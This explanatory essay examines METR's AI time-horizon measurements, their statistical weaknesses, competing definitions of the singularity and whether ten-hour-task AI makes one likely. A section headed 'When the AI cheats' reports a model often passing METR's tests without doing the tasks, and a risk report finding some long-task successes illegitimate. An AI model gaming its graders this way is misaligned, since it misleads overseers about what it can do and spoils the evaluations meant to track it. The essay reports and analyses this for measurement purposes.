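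Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at problems that involve making something run faster or score higher. So the drop probably isn't evidence of cheating, but it does mean the model's result of more than ten hours depends on a few tasks of a kind that suits it.

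### When the AI cheats

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often found ways to pass METR's tests without doing the tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding these attempts may overestimate its ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it found hard. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for fooling the grader. All three results are above ten hours, but METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

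Sol is an extreme case, but not the only one. METR concluded in a May 2026 risk report that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### The March 2026 correction and the shape of the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of b, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were overstated. Weak models' horizons tended to be understated. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's fell to 12 hours from the 14.5 hours METR had published less than two weeks earlier.

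The methods note that explains this mistake also discusses whether the logistic curve is the right shape. The curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them. A few such failures flatten the curve, which again raises the 50% horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

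Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the alternatives METR tried narrow the gap between the two, so the tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 may be partly due to the choice of curve.

The earlier *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) shows the same weakness near the one-hour mark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took people between one and two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the fitted horizon to 59 minutes. Only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours.

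### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

METR's formula treats every doubling in human time as an equal step in difficulty, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced log2(t) in the formula with a flexible function of log2(t), shared by all the AIs, which was close to a straight line outside that range. Their versions predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to be sure of.

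The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for those models are outside METR's original error bars. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are almost the same, so this criticism barely changes when AI passed a horizon of one hour or ten hours.

It matters more for forecasts, because METR's longest tasks are under 30 hours and Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason why the straight line should continue beyond them. Another flat stretch might begin at 40 hours, in which case horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the AI, or there might be a steep one. They also calculated an ability score for each AI without using human task times, and found that the scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which AI is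 more capable, and by how much, even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

### What the curve can't show about failure within a task

METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, and doesn't directly measure how the risk of failure changes during a single task. Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of 81% on one-hour tasks and 53% on ten-hour tasks. If every hour of work carried the same independent 19% risk of failure, the model would finish only about 12% of ten-hour tasks. One explanation for the difference is that the risk falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an AI that has made a good start tends to stay on track. Several analysts have drawn that conclusion from METR's data.

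Zhao shows that the curve can't establish that an AI's risk of failure falls as it works, because tasks also differ from one another. If an AI has a 10% risk of failure per hour on half of all tasks and a 50% risk on the other half, it succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Each added hour reduces the success rate by a smaller proportion (30%, then 24%, then 19%), so the risk appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task. With the right mix of easy and hard tasks, the same curve could even come from AIs whose risk of failure rises as they work.

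Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the risk of failure per hour is constant, an AI is as likely to succeed at a task twice in a row as to succeed once at a task twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, two successes in a row are as likely as one success at a task less than twice as long. Zhao estimates that for Opus 4.6 the longer task is about 1.4 times as long, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 1.9.

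That points towards rising risk, and Zhao finds no model with clear evidence of the opposite. But the result is uncertain, because the evidence for rising risk in the newer data disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task resembles a one-hour task, and METR never observes the same task at two lengths. So we can't infer from an 81% success rate on one-hour tasks how likely an AI is to get through the first hour of a longer project.

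### When AI passed one hour and ten hours

The dates below are the models' release months. The figures use Time Horizon 1.1 and cover only models with a METR figure by October 2026, which leaves out several newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol is missing because METR rejects all three of the model's results.

| Definition | Passed one hour | Passed ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 50% success, best estimate | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes) or April 2025 (o3, 121 minutes) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours) |
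| The same, with the whole 95% interval past the mark | April 2025 (o3, 74 to 201 minutes) | Not yet (Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours) |
| The same, counting failed human attempts | By February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly 77 to 88 minutes) | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 15 to 18 hours) |
| The same, private tasks only | By April 2025 (o3) | Not by March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, 7.2 hours) |
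| Software, 80% success, best estimate | By December 2025 (GPT-5.2, 66 minutes) | Not yet (Claude Mythos Preview, 3.1 hours) |
| Software, 99% success | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Visual computer use, 50% success | Not yet, on a rough conversion (Claude Mythos Preview, 10 to 26 minutes) | Not yet, on the same conversion |
| Software, 50% success, with people judging the whole result | Not measurable with this suite | Not measurable with this suite |
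| Software, 50% success, timed by people who know the project | Not measurable with this suite | Not measurable with this suite |

The date when a model first reached one hour is very uncertain, because it depends on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts. METR's January 2026 table put that model at exactly 60 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 106. Other runs, on the old or new tasks and with different software to manage them, gave 56, 57 and 59 minutes. The March correction had the least effect on models of medium strength, roughly where 3.7 Sonnet falls, but a reduction of one minute would have put it below an hour. OpenAI's o3, released two months after 3.7 Sonnet, is the first model in the January table whose whole interval is above one hour.

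The evidence for the ten-hour date is much weaker. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and both the private tasks and the correction for noisy times put it below eight hours. Zhao's fit, which handles the data differently from METR's, also ranks the models differently. It gives GPT-5.2 a horizon of 17 hours, where METR's gives 5.9, and would make the ten-hour date earlier, December 2025.

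The best estimate of the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, but METR describes it only as "at least 16 hours". Since May, METR's chart has carried the warning that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. When an AI passes nearly every task, there are almost no failures to show where the right-hand side of the curve should be, so horizons of 20 and 50 hours can fit the same results.

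METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's new tasks include some that take people far longer than any in the old suite, as well as more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse where they had to use judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

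The gap may be even wider outside benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than METR's trend suggests. He finds that the length of task AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Employees choose which tasks to give an AI, so a change in what they delegate could explain some of the difference. But their tasks include the unclear goals and missing background that METR's suite mostly leaves out.

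## What "the singularity" has been taken to mean

Nobody has built a test for Young's other phrase, "the singularity", comparable to METR's test for task length. The word entered this discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983, and others soon gave it their own meanings.

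The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, technology changes ever faster, with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, which he adopts, machines design more intelligent machines, which then design still more intelligent ones. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. Young's "undeniably zooming" is close to the loose sense. His "godlike AGI" is closer to the core sense, although it describes only the result, not the process.

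### The intelligence explosion

The core sense comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one before the twentieth century ended.

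To test Good's idea, observers would first have to find a machine that beats the best people at every intellectual task, which is elifland's stronger reading of the task phrase with no limit on task length. They would then have to see the first machine design a better one without human help, and see the new machine do the same, because an explosion requires the chain to continue.

Good's argument doesn't establish that it would, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a clearer condition, borrowed from nuclear chain reactions. Each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9, a single improvement leads to about ten in total, including itself, and then the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1,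 the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred. AI could therefore help improve AI for years without causing an explosion.

"Designing machines" can also mean several things. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so a software explosion could begin before any new factory opened.

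Chalmers breaks the argument into steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. He allows that what he calls defeaters could prevent this: disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or a deliberate effort to stop them.

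In an article for the think tank IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. The published paper does define them, but the definition of AI++ is hard to apply because it relies on the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a physicist, which nobody has a scale to measure. Chalmers admits that his argument assumes intelligence is something we can compare between systems. He also judges intelligence only by behaviour, so observers wouldn't have to settle whether a machine was conscious.

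Chalmers's timescales are loose enough that AI++ could arrive twenty years after AI+ and still fit his argument. Few people would say during those twenty years that things were "undeniably zooming". His conclusion could also come true without a singularity in his core sense. If human researchers built AI++ by training ever larger models, superintelligence would arrive without machines designing their successors. When Chalmers later replied to his commentators, his definition still included both a rapid rise to superintelligence and each generation of systems creating the next.

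### A limit on prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argues that technology will soon create intelligence greater than that of humans, and calls this "a point where our models must be discarded". He lists four ways it could happen: through a single computer, a large network that "wakes up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. His definition therefore includes a person with a sufficiently powerful implant, and it doesn't require machines to improve themselves. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so Young's 2029 falls just inside his range.

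Half of this is a claim about ability, which observers could test with the kinds of comparison Ngo proposed. The other half, that human models stop working, is much harder to check. Yudkowsky explains the idea by pointing out that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The strong form of the claim is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is completely unpredictable.

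A weak chess player who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. Forecasters might likewise correctly predict that a superhuman AI would cure a disease without knowing how. One possible test for the singularity is whether forecasters with good records suddenly start doing no better than chance on ordinary questions about prices, elections and technology. A war or a pandemic could have a similar effect, though, so anyone using this test would also need to show that AI was the cause.

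Vinge also predicts that if the singularity is never going to happen, computer hardware will stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. That period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. Chip speeds may have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but parallel computing and better software seem to have made up for it. Hardware therefore didn't stop improving in the early 2000s, but this is weak evidence for Vinge's view, since hardware can keep improving without any machine becoming superhuman.

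### Accelerating change and the date of 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a future period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. In a Q&A about the book, he says more specifically that the Singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which we can't see past, but he disagrees with the strong form of Vinge's claim. Physicists have learned a lot about black holes without entering one, and he thinks we can learn about the Singularity in the same way.

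He argues from trends. He estimates that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so people would make twenty years of progress (at the rate of the year 2000) by 2014, and another twenty in the next seven years. The twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress.

A rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that growth rates "will still be finite" but will look almost vertical to people without enhancements. No point on his curve marks the Singularity, so he had to choose a date. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

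AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That would pay for a billion such purchases, which together match humanity's 10^26. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, so the same spending would buy 10^35, a billion times humanity's total.

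AI Impacts could see no clear reason to require a factor of a billion. If machines that match all human brains are enough, the same calculation gives a date in the early 2030s. The date depends just as much on the assumed growth rate. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, and Kurzweil says that the power of information technology doubles about once a year. At that pace, a billionfold increase starting in the early 2030s would finish in the early 2060s. To finish by 2045, computing would have to double about every five months on average. Kurzweil's view that the growth rate is itself increasing allows for this, but his date then depends on that acceleration continuing for decades.

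The publisher's description of Kurzweil's follow-up, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps the date of 2045 but describes a different event, in which people connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, Kurzweil stands by his 2005 predictions. In 2045, someone could check the earlier billionfold claim by adding up the computing power built that year, but to check the millionfold claim, they would have to examine people with brain implants. Neither check would show whether unenhanced people could still follow technical progress, and no single person can follow all of it now.

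Yudkowsky groups these ideas into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky). Their basic claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. For example, someone might extend the historical trend in computing to predict the technology of 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, Vinge's strong claim implies that such a prediction is impossible, while the strong version of the intelligence explosion implies that it greatly underestimates progress. So if technology in 2045 is exactly where Kurzweil's curves put it, that will be evidence against an intelligence explosion before then.

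Yudkowsky also rejects an older definition, the moment when technology is developing fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objects that nothing follows from it. People also couldn't recognise that moment at the time, because they would have to see the slowdown first.

### Infinite growth by a finite date

In mathematics, one kind of singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A simple equation produces one:

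dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is some measure of technology, t is time and k is a positive constant. The number e says how strongly progress feeds on itself. If e is zero, x grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If e is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(−e). Starting from x₀, the solution is:

x(t) = (x₀^(−e) − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

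The expression in brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e·k·x₀^e), and at that moment x is infinite.

For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10% less time, which corresponds to an e of about 0.15. The doublings take 12, 10.8, 9.72 months and so on, so infinitely many of them take a total of 12 ÷ 0.1, or 120, months.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far | Size compared with the start |
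|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 2 times |
| 10th | 4.6 months | 78 months | About 1,000 times |
| 20th | 1.6 months | 105 months | About a million times |
| 30th | 17 days | 115 months | About a billion times |
| 50th | 2 days | 119.4 months | About 10^15 times |

With a steady 12 months per doubling, x would have grown only about a thousandfold by month 120.

Chalmers quotes a more extreme version from Yudkowsky in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of research, but once AI does the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The next doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which puts the singularity four years after AI reaches the human level. Yudkowsky later gave up this argument from hardware trends. Chalmers notes that a speed explosion like this and an intelligence explosion could each happen without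 the other. For example, machines might think faster without thinking any better.

No physical quantity can keep growing like this until it becomes infinite. Chalmers cites limits from relativity and quantum mechanics, and adds that a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop the process. In the example above, the 165th doubling would take less than a second, and by then x would be about 5 × 10^49 times its original size. If x were the number of computers, there would be almost as many as there are atoms in the Earth. On the very strict definition, then, the chance of a singularity by 2029, or by any other date, is zero.

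The equation is still useful for describing growth before it reaches a limit. It gives the latest date by which something must interrupt the trend, and it shows that most of the growth comes near the end. It also suggests testing whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Chalmers expects that speed and intelligence could go far beyond human levels before physics stopped them, and thinks this would be close enough to an infinity to be called a singularity.

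The predicted date, however, depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shrink. If each takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the infinite point moves from 120 months to 240, ten years later. The second doubling would take 11.4 months instead of 10.8, a difference of about 18 days, which few measures of technology are accurate enough to show.

### When a time horizon becomes infinite

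Time horizons have the same problem. METR says there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because an AI that could do whatever people can do would have no task length beyond which it usually failed. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so if AGI is coming, METR's curve has to grow faster than exponentially at some point, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

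A time horizon, unlike a number of computers, can become infinite without breaking any law of physics. In METR's formula, this happens if the slope of the curve, b, drops to zero. If b for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.41 to 0.2 and nothing else changed, its 12-hour horizon would grow to about 170 hours. At 0.1, it would be about 28,500 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. At zero, the AI would succeed on 81% of tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. It would still fail about one task in five, so an AI with an infinite horizon need not be close to godlike.

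A modest acceleration in the growth of AI time horizons would be hard to notice for some time. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 12 hours and the next doubling takes six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) after about 23 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it reaches a working month after about 20 months, only three months sooner. But with these shrinking doubling times the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, which never happens at a steady pace. The difference would be clearest at very long horizons, which METR's suite can't measure reliably.

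Forecasters who use this kind of model have to assume how much the curve will bend. In the AI Futures Project's model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one. According to METR, changing this factor can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and little data exists to show which value is right. METR's own straight-line extrapolation, with a doubling every six to seven months, gave a horizon of one working month in 2030.

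Very long horizons are also poorly defined. METR doesn't know whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project by working alone, or would need the usual feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

### A singularity in the economy

Economists can measure the singularity by explosive growth, for which a common threshold is world output rising by 30% or more a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. At 30%, it would double in less than three years.

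Nordhaus defines an economic singularity more loosely, as a boundary after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. In one model he discusses, new knowledge depends on the resources spent on invention raised to a power β. With a constant workforce, this is the equation above with e equal to β − 1, so growth becomes infinite if β is above one. Nordhaus notes that economists haven't taken this possibility seriously, partly because productivity growth hasn't sped up and partly because it seems implausible that invention would have no diminishing returns.

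Nordhaus focuses instead on whether computing can replace other things. He points out that it can't replace food, for example. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers or producers switch to something when its relative price falls. If it's above one for computing, producers switch so heavily that computing takes up a growing share of their costs, and the economy relies more and more on its fastest-improving input. If it's below one, labour, energy and materials become the bottleneck, and even extremely cheap computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

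He looked at American spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 and found that consumers didn't switch enough to the categories whose prices fell fastest, which tended to take up a smaller share of spending. He also tested production, where he thinks unlimited growth would have to come from. The economist Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes one simulation in which the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth in that economy slowly accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

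Hanson reports that four of the simulated economy's six predictions had the wrong sign in the real data. According to a summary in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, growth in productivity and wages was slowing when it should have been speeding up, and capital was falling relative to output. The share of income going to owners of capital was rising, as predicted, but would need about a century to approach 100%. Computing would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

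Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. This was reasonable given his data, but his tests use slow-moving averages from before today's AI and would detect a sudden change only after it had begun. One participant in the forum discussion objected that he relied on a small amount of fairly recent data and strong assumptions about how technology would affect the economy. The participant still counted the results as evidence against an early singularity, and would have put the chance of one by 2100 below 50% on economic arguments alone. Others compared his approach with David Roodman's model, which extrapolates the economy's long-run acceleration with fewer assumptions about its causes.

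### Takeoff and effective compute

Tom Davidson's measure, which elifland mentioned in his reply to Young, tracks AI more directly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. To do this, he estimates how much more "effective compute" developers need, a measure that combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

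*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects the step from 20% to 100% to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. It describes the percentages as shares of all human jobs, but Davidson's own wording refers to cognitive tasks. The difference matters because a nurse's job includes work that isn't cognitive, so AI could do every cognitive task in the economy and nurses would still have jobs.

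As elifland complained, a forecaster who knew that effective compute was doubling every month still wouldn't know whether AI was curing diseases or running companies. The range from 20% to 100% is easier to picture, but "could readily automate" describes what AI can do, which may be far ahead of how companies use it. To measure that, observers would need to test AI on a representative sample of the work done in 2020, and none of the benchmarks discussed so far comes close to covering that work.

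### What bettors found unclear

A prediction market on the singularity needs a definition that can settle bets. In the play-money market *How many years until the singularity?* (2022), the creator defined it as the moment when "a recursively self-improving AI outpowers the combined might of human civilization", and promised only to try their best to settle the market when the time came. The expected answer at one point was 23 years from December 2022, or late 2045, almost the same as Kurzweil's date.

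One bettor asked what would happen if AI became powerful but stayed passive, with people in charge and safeguards in place. They called this "a superhuman pet" and thought it would be a large improvement on tools like Google, but not the sudden break they associated with a singularity. They would have counted an unrestrained AI as a singularity, even if it was benevolent. The reply was that the market required a runaway singularity.

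That answer adds a loss of human control, which wasn't explicit in the original wording and isn't part of Good's definition. If Good's machine were docile, it could set off a complete intelligence explosion and the market would remain open. Vinge thought a docile outcome unlikely because a machine that intelligent would not be our tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits.

Bettors would still have to decide what "outpowers" means, since it could refer to wealth, weapons, computing power or the ability to win a conflict. They might also be unable to settle the bet, either because the AI never used its power and went unnoticed or because no people survived. It's also unclear whether other AI systems count as part of human civilisation. If those that people control do, civilisation becomes more powerful as the technology improves, and an AI would have to exceed that combined power to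 outpower it.

### The definitions as tests

| Definition | What people would observe | Could they date it? | Could it happen without the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI that beats the best people at everything intellectual, then a series of better successors that AI designs | Roughly, after several generations | Yes, if it happened inside AI companies and the economy was slow to respond |
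| Core sense (Chalmers) | The same process, ending in AI as far beyond the best person as that person is beyond a mouse | Roughly, because no scale measures that distance | Not without an intelligence explosion, but without the rest |
| Limit on prediction (Vinge) | Greater-than-human intelligence of any kind, followed by a collapse in the accuracy of forecasts | The intelligence, roughly; the collapse, only afterwards | Yes, for example through brain implants |
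| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, or a year's new computing worth a billion times all human brains | The computing total, yes; the loss of understanding, no | Yes, because the hardware could exist without software to match |
| Mathematical singularity | A measure of technology becoming infinite | Only in the equation | No, because it can't happen to a physical quantity |
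| Infinite time horizon (METR) | AI that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length | Not with METR's current tasks | Yes, if AI matched people but didn't surpass them |
| Economic singularity | World output growing by 30% or more a year | Yes, to within about a year, once the figures are out | Yes, if companies widely used AI that was only as good as people |
| End of takeoff (Davidson) | AI that could readily do every cognitive task in the 2020 economy | Only by estimating from a sample of tasks | Yes, if companies were slow to use it or it stopped improving |
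| Overpowering civilisation (the play-money market) | A self-improving AI that has escaped control and is stronger than humanity | Only if it used its power and someone was left to judge | Yes, if it was strong enough to win but the economy didn't grow |

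## Whether ten-hour AI makes a singularity likely

Young and his commenters disagreed about the chance of a singularity given that AI can do tasks that take a human one to ten hours, but none of them stated that probability. We can only infer Young's estimate from his two forecasts, and he may not have had a particular value in mind.

### Reconstructing the missing number

The simplest reconstruction is to add his 10% for a singularity to his 60% for one-to-ten-hour AI, then divide the 10% by the 70% total, which gives 14%. If he meant the 60% to apply only where no singularity has happened, it covers 60% of the remaining 90%, or 54%. The total is then 64%, and the answer is 10/64, or 16%.

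Both results are upper limits, and any chance of AI that goes past ten hours without a singularity lowers them.

| Chance of longer-task AI without a singularity | If the 60% is unconditional | If the 60% assumes no singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 15.6% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

Young's numbers therefore imply a probability of 10% to 16%. The commenter who objected was estimating a different probability, which they thought was at least 15%, so the similar figures don't show that the two nearly agreed.

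They were writing about AI that does ten-hour tasks, which is the top of Young's range. If AI stops at tasks of around three hours in half of the scenarios in his 60%, only the other 30 percentage points count, and the chance of a singularity rises to 10/40, or 25%.

The commenter also allowed more time. Young's 10% covers only a singularity that has happened by 2029, while the commenter meant one that follows within months or years of ten-hour AI. Suppose that if AI reaches Young's range, it does so in the four years before his imagined morning, with every date equally likely, and that any singularity follows exactly two years later. Only half of the singularities would then have happened by 2029. Young's 10% chance of a singularity by that date would therefore imply a 20% chance of one eventually, which is 29% of his 70% chance of ten-hour AI. He could have agreed that the chance of ten-hour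 AI leading to a singularity was well above 15% without changing either forecast.

### The argument for a fivefold speed-up

The commenter's case for a high figure doesn't require AI to have original ideas. Suppose writing code, running experiments and doing basic data analysis take up 80% of a researcher's time. If AI takes over all of that, she can spend her whole week on the other 20% and do five times as much of it. In general, freeing a share s of someone's time multiplies their output by 1/(1 − s).

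After a year at that pace, an AI company would have done five years of work. The commenter thought the company would probably find large improvements in its algorithms, because current ones are far less efficient than the human brain. They expected AGI to be within reach about a year after a company had ten-hour AI in-house, unless the company or a government chose to hold back. Companies have stronger models than they release, so much of that year could pass before the public saw ten-hour AI.

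Another participant asked where the factor of five came from. The commenter estimated that AI with ten-hour software skills could automate roughly 50 to 80% of tasks, but admitted that the reasoning was hazy. The formula gives a gain of five at 80% and only two at 50%.

The formula also assumes that the AI's share of the work takes none of the researcher's time. If instructing the AI and checking its results takes 10% of her old week, the same work still takes her 30% of that week, and the gain falls from 5 to 3.3. METR says that converting a time horizon into a research speed-up would require data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. Doubling the horizon wouldn't double the degree of automation, because although the AI might need help half as often, its remaining failures would probably be more complex and take longer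 to fix.

### The reply about computing power

AI researchers also need computers to run experiments, and more labour doesn't create more computers. One participant pointed out that algorithms already have plenty of room for improvement, so having that room is no reason to expect progress to speed up. If a shortage of computing power meant that five times the labour produced only 1.1 times the research output, little would change. The original commenter accepted that the gains would level off, but thought this would happen only after the company had made several years' worth of progress with its existing computers.

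Two standard formulas from economics show how much depends on this. Let L be labour and C be computing power, both starting at 1. The Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights is:

output = L^0.5 × C^0.5

Five times the labour gives 5^0.5, or 2.2 times the output. More labour always helps, though by less and less.

The other formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which lets economists choose how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and an exponent of −1, which makes the two poor substitutes, it becomes:

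output = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Now five times the labour gives 1.7 times the output. Even unlimited labour can't more than double output, because 1/L never falls below zero.

| Labour | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, CES with exponent −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

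The two formulas give modestly different results when labour grows fivefold, but very different results when it grows a hundredfold. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI workers join it. This roughly hundredfold increase would make research ten times as productive under one formula and less than twice as productive under the other.

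Equal weights are also only an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company spends efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of the budget. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. With that weight, five times the labour gives 1.7 times the output under Cobb-Douglas and 1.4 times under CES. To get the participant's hypothetical 1.1, labour's weight would have to be about 6% under Cobb-Douglas or 11% under CES.

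Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power in AI research was inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and computing power each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

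The supply of computers also grows. Another participant in the original discussion thought near-term AI would speed up research mainly by making money, which companies could spend on more computing power. If labour rises fivefold and computing power doubles, output rises to 3.2 times its original level under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9 times under CES, so most of the difference between the formulas disappears. But adding computing power takes longer than adding AI workers, and it can meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

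### Which ten-hour AI each side needs

The fivefold speed-up requires AI to do most of the ten-hour tasks in AI research well enough that people rarely need to check its work. METR's 50% horizon is a much lower standard. Redwood Research estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would then shrink to four to six hours on a company's own tasks, and the model would still fail about half the tasks of that length.

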